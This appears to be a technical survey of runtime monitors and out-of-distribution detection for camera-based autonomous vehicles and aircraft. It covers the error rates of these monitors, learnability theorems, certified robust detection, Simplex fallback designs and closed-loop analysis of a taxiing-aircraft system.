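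To measure this monitor's miss rate directly, engineers would have to lose the vehicle many times. The 2020 method calculates the rate from the detector's errors instead. A program rewrites the monitor's rule as a probability formula and splits it into smaller probabilities, using whatever independence assumptions the engineers have supplied. For the lost pipeline, the result is

miss rate = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − f − u)^d.

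Here f is the chance that the detector reports a pipeline when there is none, and u is the chance that it can't tell. With f = 10% and u = 0, as in the paper's simulations, the monitor misses 47% of losses when d is 5 and 96% when d is 30. The monitor is nearly useless at d = 30, even with a detector that is right 90% of the time, because one false sighting in 31 readings cancels the alarm. Engineers can calculate this before building anything and could change the rule, for example to ignore one contrary reading in six. For d = 5, the same calculation then gives a miss rate of about 11% instead of 47%, though false alarms would become more frequent.

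The formula assumes that errors in successive readings are independent given the true situation, but real errors often persist. If the detector were wrong either for the whole period or not at all, the miss rate would be 10% for any d. Ruchkin and colleagues ran 73 simulated missions, some with independent errors and some with persistent ones. They report that the method was about as accurate as counting the monitor's own errors, and more accurate when data were scarce. They also report that it needs correct independence assumptions. This requirement is a serious limitation for cameras, because consecutive images are nearly identical.

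### Errors over many decisions

Small error rates also add up when a system makes many decisions. A robot's planner might propose one action after another until a checker accepts one. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts each unsafe action with a probability of 1%. If the planner proposes 100 unsafe actions and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for an error rate of 5%, with the chance of at least one wrong acceptance reaching 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. If the errors are not independent, the chance for 100 proposals at a 1% error rate could be anything from 1%, if the errors always coincide, to 100%, if they never do.

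Wan and colleagues recommend certifying a whole set of actions before the planner chooses. If the probability that the set contains any unsafe action is at most 1%, that limit holds no matter how many actions the planner tries or how it picks them. For a run with many steps, they prove that

P(violation during the run) ≤ Γ + Σ ε_t + η.

Γ is the probability that the system's true state ever lies outside its estimated range. ε_t is the probability that the checker errs at step t even with a correct estimate, and η is the remaining risk in the proof made before deployment. If the checker performs a fixed, correct calculation, every ε_t is zero, so the sum is zero.

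As Zhao and colleagues note, a program's chance of running without failure for any length of time is at least the probability that it is perfect. A proof for a whole envelope has a similar advantage because, if it is correct, it holds for every accepted input, however many there are. When the guarantee depends on an assumption whose failure rate is estimated, each image adds some risk. A car that processes 10 images per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so one undetected failure per million images means up to a 3.6% chance of failure each hour. If the same number of failures come in runs of 100 consecutive images, there are fewer separate incidents and the chance falls to about 0.036%.

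Better checking can't remove the risk in the state estimate. Suppose driving fast is safe on a dry road but not on ice, and the two roads look similar to the car's sensors. Let α be the chance that the checker permits fast driving on ice, and β the chance that it forbids it on a dry road. Let δ be the largest difference between the two roads in the probability of any set of observations. Wan and colleagues prove that

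α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.1 and α must be at most 1%, the checker can permit fast driving on a dry road at most 11% of the time, however it uses the data. Designers can still choose a speed that is safe on both roads, show in advance that the car will never encounter ice, or hand control to a fallback.

### Limiting false alarms over an unlimited time

Error probabilities also accumulate over repeated statistical tests. If a monitor tests an assumption every second, with a small chance of a false alarm each time, it will almost certainly raise one eventually. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the monitor runs forever. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state that supports a proof about a system with random behaviour. Its value may go up or down at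 any step, but on average it must fall by a required amount, or at least not rise.

In their example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance 25% of the time. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. A slope in the middle of the route may make slips more frequent and invalidate the certificate there. A single slip is not enough to show this, so the monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets on slips, starting with a wealth of 1. If it stakes 40% of its wealth each time, their scoring rule multiplies the wealth by 1.3 after a slip and by 0.9 after a step forward. At the expected slip rate of 25%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a monitor that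 raises an alarm only at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* uses the same kind of bet, but its limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 1% per episode, 100 independent episodes could again have up to a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Designers can lower the alarm threshold early in an episode to detect problems sooner, but this raises the limit on false alarms. An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition no longer holds, which doesn't necessarily mean the system is about to become unsafe.

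Neither guarantee covers misses. Giacobbe and colleagues prove the limit on false alarms but evaluate detection accuracy by experiment. They can prove the limit because the certificate specifies how the system should behave if all is well. Detection depends on how the system behaves when something is wrong, which the certificate doesn't specify. If the slope raises the slip rate to 50%, the bets described above typically bring the wealth to 20 in about 40 steps. At 30% they need about 600 steps, and the robot may have left the slope by then. At 26% the certificate's condition is still false, but with this stake the wealth tends to shrink, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. With smaller stakes, the monitor would eventually detect such a slight change, but it would react more slowly to a large one. The monitors in both papers therefore adapt their stakes to what they have observed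 so far.

The monitor can check some of a certificate's conditions without betting. For example, if the certificate's value must stay between two limits, the monitor can compute the value at each observed state and raise an alarm exactly when it is outside them, so there are no false alarms. The requirement that the value decrease on average is harder to check because it depends on all the steps the robot might have taken, and the monitor observes only the one it took.

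## What can be proved about the detector itself?

A proof about false alarms requires only a description of normal operation, but a proof about misses requires assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs the system might encounter. The known results differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Learning from familiar examples alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a detector can learn to reject unfamiliar inputs without training on any. The learning algorithm gets labelled examples from the familiar distribution only. It must produce a classifier that gives familiar inputs their correct class and puts everything else in one extra class, "unfamiliar". The test data mix both kinds of input in an unknown proportion.

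OOD detection is "learnable" for a collection of possible distribution pairs (one familiar, one unfamiliar) if a single algorithm works for all of them. As the number of training examples grows, the algorithm's expected error rate on every pair must approach the lowest that any permitted classifier can reach, at a speed that doesn't depend on the pair.

Let R_in(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error rate on unfamiliar inputs, and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every α,

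min [(1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)] = (1 − α) · min R_in(h) + α · min R_out(h),

where each minimum is over all permitted classifiers. On the left, one classifier has to handle the whole mixture. On the right, we may choose one classifier for the familiar inputs and another for the unfamiliar ones. The two sides are equal only if a single classifier can do both jobs as well as two specialists. The learner needs such a classifier because its training data contain no information about α, so its result has to be nearly the best for every α at once.

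Overlapping distributions violate this condition. Suppose familiar values spread evenly between 0 and 2 on a line, and unfamiliar values spread evenly between 1 and 3. Accepting everything gives no errors on familiar values, and rejecting everything gives none on unfamiliar ones, so the right side is zero. But half of each distribution lies between 1 and 2, and a detector has to accept or reject each value there:

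| What the detector does between 1 and 2 | Error rate if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar | Error rate if 90% are unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 5% | 45% |
| Accepts half of the values | 25% | 25% |
| Rejects everything | 45% | 5% |

No detector can get both error rates below 25%, although 5% is possible in each case separately. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit holds even when both distributions are known exactly. Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not learnable over all pairs of distributions, for any type of classifier that can divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar in more than one way.

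A network can also produce overlapping activations for two groups of images that don't themselves overlap. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, dogs and cats produced almost the same activations, so a detector that reads only those activations involves the same choice as the detector on the line.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that detection can be learnable despite an overlap if the learner knows α in advance. In the example, a learner that knew α was 10% would accept everything between 1 and 2 and reach the best possible error rate of 5%. But developers rarely know α.

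### Do separate distributions make detection possible?

Fang and colleagues prove that, for many types of classifier, detection is not learnable even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For the standard neural networks they consider, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images satisfy that condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But the positive result, though correct, is unusable for images, because when there is one familiar class, another of their theorems requires classifiers that can draw almost every possible boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. There are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a network would need about 10²³⁶ bits of parameters to represent every such boundary.

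Garov and Chaudhuri show that separation is not enough even if the classifier can be any function, so the difficulty isn't only a matter of network size. If the training examples spread evenly over an interval, the familiar distribution might cover the whole interval, and the detector should then accept all of it. But the distribution might instead consist of billions of separate points with unfamiliar inputs in the gaps, and the detector should then reject nearly all of the interval. However many examples the learner draws, some set of separate points is dense enough to look the same as the full interval.

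They also prove that no learning rule can keep its expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every separate pair. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, compared with an error rate of 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

They get more encouraging results by distinguishing two kinds of learning. In uniform learning, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance and applies to every pair of distributions. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm always finishes with a sufficiently accurate detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution and may have no upper limit. Their results for separate distributions are:

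| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| One of the two distributions has a density that changes gradually, within a known limit | Possible | Possible under the same condition |
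| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| A convex region, and familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

If all unfamiliar inputs are known to be farther than τ from every training example, the detector can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It then has no misses, and it raises a false alarm only when a familiar input is farther than τ from every training example. The learner can estimate how often this happens from fresh familiar examples, and can collect more training examples until the rate is low enough.

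A detector that accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape containing the training examples can reject almost every new familiar input. This happens if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle, because the shape is then a polygon that touches the circle only at the examples. Requiring the familiar inputs to have a probability density rules this out, because they cannot then concentrate on a curve.

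Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have properties like these. Fang and colleagues likewise consider detection learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, but call it an open question whether it is learnable when the images are similar.

In a safety argument, however, the minimum distance is an assumption based on an estimate, because familiar examples can't establish how close an unfamiliar input might come. Distance between pixels is also a poor measure of danger. Turning a camera slightly changes nearly every pixel in a picture of a road, while debris on the road changes only a few. An image with debris can therefore be closer to a training image than many ordinary images. If τ is small enough to exclude the debris, the detector will reject most ordinary images too.

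### Guaranteed low confidence around unfamiliar images

If developers supply specific unfamiliar images, a verifier can prove that a detector will not miss slightly altered versions of them. Detectors based on a network's confidence (its highest class probability) are easy to defeat, since tiny changes to an unfamiliar image can make the network confident. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore trains networks whose confidence provably stays low under small changes to such an image. This complements Cheng's guarantee for activation monitors, which prevents false alarms near familiar images.

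The neighbourhood contains every image in which each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from the original by at most ε. As in Cheng's method, a program computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, one layer at a time.

At the last layer, the program bounds the difference between every pair of class scores. If no score can exceed another by more than u, and there are K classes, then

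confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−u)).

With ten classes and u = 1, the confidence is at most 23%, but with u = 5 the formula allows 94%. Training therefore penalizes large score differences around images from a large, varied collection of photographs. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for apes, receives a picture of a chimpanzee, and the program guarantees that the network's confidence stays below 22.7% for any change of up to 0.01 per pixel. A detector trained on the same collection without the bounds had only 15% confidence on the original picture, but after a change of this size it classified the picture as a dog with 100% confidence.

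The bounds become loose in deep networks, which limits the classifier's accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this problem with a method called ProoD, which uses two networks. A small one estimates the probability s that the image is familiar, and a classifier of any size estimates the class probabilities on the supposition that it is. The final probability of a class is

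s · (the classifier's probability for that class) + (1 − s) / K.

Since the classifier's probability can't exceed 1, the confidence is at most s + (1 − s)/K. If the verifier proves that s stays below 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood and there are ten classes, the confidence there is at most 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. Only the small network has to be verified. It has five layers plus pooling and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for the earlier method's network.

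The table gives results for both methods. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit on the AUROC when an attacker may change every unfamiliar image by up to ε per pixel. "Ordinary accuracy" is that of a network trained without any of these measures:

| Method and familiar images | ε | Ordinary accuracy, accuracy with method | Unfamiliar images | AUROC without changes | Guaranteed AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
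| 2020 method, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.4%, 98.7% | Clothing | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| 2020 method, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.4%, 98.7% | Letters | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| 2020 method, house numbers | 0.03 | 95.5%, 96.3% | CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| 2020 method, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1%, 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.0%, 95.0% | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.1% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.4%, 77.2% | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.3% |
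| ProoD, photographs of animals | 0.01 | 96.3%, 97.3% | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |

Accuracy falls only slightly in every row, although the 2020 method's CIFAR-10 network started out less accurate than ProoD's. When Meinke and colleagues retrained the 2020 method on the same assorted photographs as ProoD, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.4%. The guarantees are strong when the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, as with house numbers and photographs of objects. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC is below the 50% that guessing would give. This is still better than a detector without such training, whose AUROC on this task fell from 92.4% to 11.0% under attack in the 2020 experiments.

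A better verifier would hardly improve ProoD's guaranteed AUROC. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attacks that Meinke and colleagues tried brought the AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value, so the guarantee could rise by at most that much.

The certificates cover small neighbourhoods around particular unfamiliar images, not unfamiliar inputs in general. With ε = 0.01, a pixel can change by about 2.5 of its 255 brightness steps. A second photograph of the same chimpanzee would therefore need its own certificate. The good results on collections not used in training are only statistical evidence that many such certificates would succeed. The proof is also of little use during operation, because the system would have to determine that an image was unfamiliar before it could apply the guarantee.

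A guaranteed AUROC also doesn't limit the miss rate at the threshold developers choose. AUROC averages over all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, so it can be well above zero even if every unfamiliar image's certified bound is above the threshold. Meinke and colleagues reported in 2022 that no existing method, including theirs, could give a useful bound on the miss rate under attack.

ProoD has one guarantee that isn't built around specific unfamiliar images. Ordinary ReLU networks become increasingly confident as an input moves far from the training data in almost any direction. Meinke and colleagues constrain the small network's last layer so that the confidence instead falls towards 1/K, under a mild condition that held in every case they checked. But this guarantee applies only in the limit, as input values grow without bound. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so it doesn't restrict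 the network's confidence on any actual image.

### Testing a whole batch of new inputs

Developers often have unlabelled data from the place where they want to use a system, such as a day of recordings from a new city. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, use such data to decide whether a classifier is safe to use there. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It either rejects the test inputs as a whole or accepts them and returns a classifier. It must meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

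- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The second requirement rules out an algorithm that always rejects. Neither requirement restricts how the test distribution may differ from the training one.

One of their theorems is about halfspaces, classifiers that divide the input space with a flat boundary and label each side differently. The theorem holds when the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and one halfspace correctly labels both the training and the test data. Under these conditions, an algorithm meets both requirements with a failure probability of at most 1% and runs in time d^O(log 1/ε).

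For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, every training example below 0.98 is labeled "no", every one above 1.02 is labeled "yes", and there are none in between. The true boundary must lie in this gap. If only 3 of 10,000 test inputs fall in the gap, any boundary drawn there gets at most those 3 wrong, so the algorithm can accept. If many test inputs fall in the gap, it has to reject.

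If every test input were close to 5, far from most of the Gaussian training data, a good OOD detector would reject them all, but the boundary test would accept them because every possible boundary gives them the same label. Klivans and colleagues' test therefore checks whether the shift could cause errors, which is also what Guérin and colleagues recommend for runtime monitors.

When the inputs have many dimensions, the boundary may lie so far from the centre that almost all training examples have the same label and the algorithm can't locate the boundary. It then predicts the common label for every input and checks that the test inputs don't lie far out in any direction, where the other label might apply. It checks this by comparing averages of products of the test inputs' values with the same averages for the Gaussian distribution.

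These methods are far from practical for perception networks. For d = 100 and ε = 1%, d^(log 1/ε) is about 1.6 billion, before accounting for the theorem's unknown constant. Some slightly richer classifiers are harder still. If the "yes" region can be any convex shape, every such algorithm's running time grows exponentially with d.

The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the labels, because unlabelled test inputs can't show whether the correct answers have changed. For example, the right speed for a certain view of the road may be lower in the new city because drivers there behave differently, yet the inputs may look exactly as before. Klivans and colleagues allow for this by defining λ as the smallest sum of training and test error that any single classifier of the permitted type can achieve. The guaranteed error rate includes a multiple of λ, and they prove that some dependence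 on λ is unavoidable. But nobody can measure λ without labels from the new city.

Finally, accepting a batch bounds only the average error rate on the distribution that produced the recordings. It doesn't show that the answer for any particular image is right, and the bound doesn't apply to the next day's images if the weather changes.

### Rejecting individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for a classifier that can reject some inputs and answer the rest. The training inputs follow a distribution P and the test inputs any other distribution Q. The algorithm receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and chooses both a classifier and the set of inputs on which to use it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

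(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted and misclassified) ≤ ε.

The first term limits false alarms on familiar inputs, and the second limits harmful misses. The definition sets no fixed limit on how much of Q the algorithm rejects, because sometimes it should reject nearly all of it. The rejected share of Q is still at most the rejected share of P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. If the algorithm rejects 1% of P and that distance is 0.3, it rejects at most 31% of Q.

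An example on a line shows why unlabelled test inputs help. Suppose the correct label is "yes" inside one unknown interval and "no" everywhere else, and all the training examples are labelled "no". The interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring examples or beyond the outermost ones. Without test inputs, the algorithm can't tell which gaps to reject, and an adversary who finds the interval can repeatedly send inputs from it. With 1,000 test inputs, the algorithm can reject every gap that contains more than 10 of them and answer "no" elsewhere. If the interval is in a rejected gap, the algorithm makes no errors. Otherwise, the interval's gap contains at most 10 test inputs, so the algorithm misclassifies at most 10 of the 1,000, or 1%.

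For more complicated classifiers, their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier, then looks for another that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees on many test inputs. Nothing in the training data favors either classifier, so Rejectron rejects every input on which they disagree, and repeats the search. The achievable ε is roughly √(D/n), where n is the number of examples of each kind and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted classifiers are. Without a shift, ε would be roughly D/n. If D is 10 and n is 100,000, the two values are 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(D/n) rate is unavoidable under shift.

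This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the learner has test inputs and a different goal. In the earlier example of overlapping distributions, a value of 1.5 could be familiar or unfamiliar, so an OOD detector will sometimes misclassify it. Rejectron can accept it either way if the classifier's answer is right.

The guarantee is still an average over all test inputs, including the rejected ones. If a system rejects 90% of the inputs and misclassifies another 1%, it meets an error limit of 1%, even though one in ten of the answers it gives is wrong. Like the batch test, the proof assumes that correct labels don't change between training and use, and that some permitted classifier labels every input correctly. A large image network has such a high VC dimension that √(D/n) would probably exceed 1 for any realistic training set.

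Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting the 2020 definition can also provide a batch test. A natural way is to reject the whole batch when the algorithm rejects too many of its inputs. The reverse is harder, and deciding about single inputs appears to need much more computation, even for simple classifiers.

### Checking a monitor against a model of the system

The strongest guarantee about missed alarms requires a complete probabilistic model of the system. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, Van der Maas and Junges (2025) assume that engineers have a hidden Markov model, which lists the system's possible states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the observation each state produces. The monitor receives only the observations.

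In their example, a car is on a dry road, on an icy one or off the road. Its sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" in both other states. The probabilities in the model imply the following for 40 typical runs that start on a dry road:

1. At the next step, 36 cars are on ice and 4 are off the road. The sensor reports "icy" for all 40.
2. One step later, 18 of the 36 are back on a dry road, 9 are still on ice and 9 have left the road. The first 4 remain off the road.

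The readings "dry, icy, icy" therefore occur in 22 runs, and in 13 of them the car is off the road. The risk of this sequence is 13/22, or 59%, while the risk of "dry, icy" is 4/40, or 10%. With an alarm threshold of 25%, the monitor should raise an alarm after the first sequence but not after the second. A monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for every sequence of up to three readings.

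Van der Maas and Junges' program checks this by searching for a sequence that exceeds the risk threshold but triggers no alarm. A second search looks for false alarms. If neither search finds anything, the monitor is correct for sequences up to the chosen length. The program can also build monitors. A learning algorithm proposes a monitor, the verifier returns a sequence on which it is wrong, and the algorithm corrects it. These steps repeat until the verifier finds no more errors.

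Testing on random sequences is a weaker check than using the verifier. When the learning algorithm relied on up to 100,000 random sequences instead, it produced monitors that missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks.

In one benchmark, the search for missed alarms covered about 10²² sequences in 6 seconds. But the problem is hard in general (coNP-complete), and longer sequences can take far more time. For the three-state car, a check for false alarms took at most a second for sequences of up to 10 readings, and about 21 minutes for up to 25, which is two and a half seconds of driving at ten readings per second.

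"No missed alarms" also means only that the monitor responds correctly to the risk calculated from the observations. The proof does not establish that it detects every car that leaves the road. After "dry, icy", four of the 40 cars are off the road and the verified monitor raises no alarm for any of them, which counts as correct because the risk is below the threshold.

That calculation depends on the model. If worn tyres raised the chance of leaving the road at the first step from 10% to 30%, the risk after "dry, icy" would be 30%. The monitor should then raise an alarm but wouldn't, although the proof would still be valid for the original model. The monitor can't detect the change from those two readings, because worn tyres don't affect them.

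For a camera-based system, the model would also need the probability of each network output in every state of the road, including states nobody has recorded. Engineers may be able to estimate these probabilities for rain or darkness by collecting data, but they can't for a condition they haven't thought of, and the model assigns no probability to such a condition.

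## What happens after the alarm, and does the guarantee survive in a closed loop?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to one input at a time, but a vehicle's position depends on all earlier control actions. If a network estimates that a taxiing aircraft is too far left, the controller steers right, and the next camera image shows the runway from a different position. This loop can correct an error or make it worse. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft with a network trained only on images from clear mornings. Rain began 20 seconds into each run, the network's position estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

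The loop can also make large errors harmless. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) therefore searches for images that make the whole system fail, which may not be the images that cause the network's largest errors. A later paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), compares system failures with prediction errors for a taxiing aircraft. Some large prediction errors caused no accident, apparently because the planner could handle them. One view of a runway led to failure by day but not by night, when the runway lights helped the network locate the aircraft.

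An alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback to save the vehicle. Braking is a good response 30 metres from an obstacle, but not 3 metres from it.

### A verified controller in reserve

The classic design for acting on an alarm is the Simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simpler verified backup and a rule that switches to the backup before the untrusted controller can cause an accident. The rule in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability for the Safety* (2022) computes every position a car could soon reach and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle. The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground with a predefined roll and pull.

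In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently after the alarm, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after a potentially unsafe command. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows switching in both directions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses runtime checks instead of verifying the backup in advance, so even the backup can be a neural network.

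*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still bases switching on Simplex. But the Simplex switching rule depends on the vehicle's state, and an aircraft that relies on a camera may have only the network's estimate of that state.

### Working out which perception errors matter

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive the assumption about the network from the rest of the system. Their case study is an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

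The simplest version of their model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right bands, and the heading into left, straight and right. At each step the controller reads the network's estimate and chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The method has five steps:

1. Check that the controller and the aircraft model are safe when every estimate is correct. This reveals design faults that have nothing to do with perception.
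2. Remove the camera and the network, and let the estimates take any value, however wrong. Some sequences of estimates now lead off the taxiway.
3. Work backwards from these failures to find the last point at which a different estimate would have prevented each one.
4. Forbid the estimates that lead to failure from that point. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption: the system is safe if and only if the network produces only these sequences.
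5. Use the assumption as a runtime monitor, which aborts the run when the network produces a forbidden estimate.

This proves the first premise of the assume-guarantee rule, and the monitor replaces the second. The network's size doesn't matter because the analysis doesn't use the network's internals. With three bands, the combined model of controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 bands, these numbers rise to 92,709 and 301, and the computation takes about 82 seconds on a laptop.

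The model implies the following rules for a single step. Their mirror images also hold:

| True position and heading | Commands that avoid immediate failure |
| --- | --- |
| Centre, straight | Any |
| Centre, heading left | Straight or right |
| Right, straight | Straight or left |
| Right, heading right | Left only |

Păsăreanu and colleagues turn such rules into local specifications, which list the acceptable estimates for each true position. In the last row, the controller turns left if the estimate is "centre, heading right", "right, straight" or "right, heading right". The network can therefore misjudge the aircraft's position by several metres without causing an accident. But if it estimates the position correctly but reports the heading as left, the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

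Developers can check local specifications on individual labelled images, but they need sequences to test the full assumption. A network that always meets the local specifications also satisfies the assumption. The industrial partner uses the local specifications to help write requirements for the network, which is probably their most practical use. They are also a better test target than plain accuracy because they allow errors that the controller can handle.

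### Can the monitor detect a violation without the true position?

The weakest assumption refers to both the network's estimates and the aircraft's true positions. The aircraft can't check it in flight, because it uses the network precisely when it doesn't know its true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. This one can be much stricter, because it must forbid an estimate that would cause failure from even one of the positions the aircraft might be in.

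Sometimes no sequence is acceptable. Suppose the aircraft could be either at the left edge heading left or at the right edge heading right. It has to turn right in the first case and left in the second, so every estimate leads to failure in at least one case.

In the case study, the monitor can compute the aircraft's true position because the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and the model determines exactly where each command takes it. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. If the aircraft is at the right edge heading right and the network outputs "centre, straight", the monitor rejects the estimate even though it looks normal. It does so before the controller acts, so there is no detection delay.

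This only works if the aircraft moves as the model predicts, which is a strong assumption because its position could then be calculated largely without a camera. If a gust pushes the aircraft one band to the right, the monitor continues from the wrong position and may accept a dangerous estimate. The program can directly check whether a sequence of estimates is permitted, but the conclusion that the aircraft stays on the taxiway also depends on an estimated assumption about its motion.

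The monitor is also very restrictive. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined it with error rates measured on 11,108 images. Their analysis in a program called PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. But the chance that the monitor aborts the run because of a violation approaches 100% as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The error rates listed in the paper imply about an 8% chance of an abort within two decisions and 49% within ten.

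The model doesn't include what the aircraft does after the abort. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu describes the response as going to a "safe fail state". A moving aircraft may not be able to reach one in time. For example, an aircraft 7 metres right of the centre line, heading 30 degrees to the right at 5 metres per second, crosses the 8-metre limit in 0.4 seconds unless it slows down or turns.

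### How much does a runtime guard reduce the failure rate?

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, calculate how likely the same kind of system is to fail when the network makes its usual mistakes. They replace the camera and network with a table of probabilities, taken from the network's results on the same number of images. These are the figures for heading:

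| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table divides position into five bands. PRISM combines both tables with the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

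A guard then checks the network's activations against learned rules that associate certain neuron values with wrong answers, such as one neuron being off while another is on. If an image matches one of these rules, the system rejects it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, it aborts the run, for example by handing control to the pilot. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%.

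The paper shows the failure probabilities only as curves, but the models listed in the extended version imply these approximate values:

| Run length | Leaves taxiway, without and with guard | Turns too far, without and with guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 steps | 0.9%, 0.4% | 1.7%, 0.8% |
| 30 steps | 21%, 14% | 25%, 13% |

The network assigns the wrong heading category to 30% of images, but fewer than 1% of four-step runs leave the taxiway, because many wrong estimates are harmless or come early enough to correct. Over 30 steps, about a fifth of runs leave it. The guard roughly halves three of the four failure probabilities and reduces the other by a third, but one is still 14%, which is far too high for an aircraft.

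Part of the improvement may come from aborting, because an aborted run no longer counts as a possible failure. If the system aborts after three rejections in a row, and rejections are independent, it aborts on about 0.6% of steps, or in 16% of 30-step runs. A dirty lens would cause consecutive images to be rejected together, so aborts could be much more common. In the model, the aircraft also stays in place while the camera takes extra images, but a real aircraft moving at 5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres during three images taken a tenth of a second apart.

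Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that account for the limited number of images but not for new conditions, because the analysis assumes that the images are representative and that their distribution doesn't change. The model also applies the probabilities independently at each step, so it can't represent an evening on which every image is dark.

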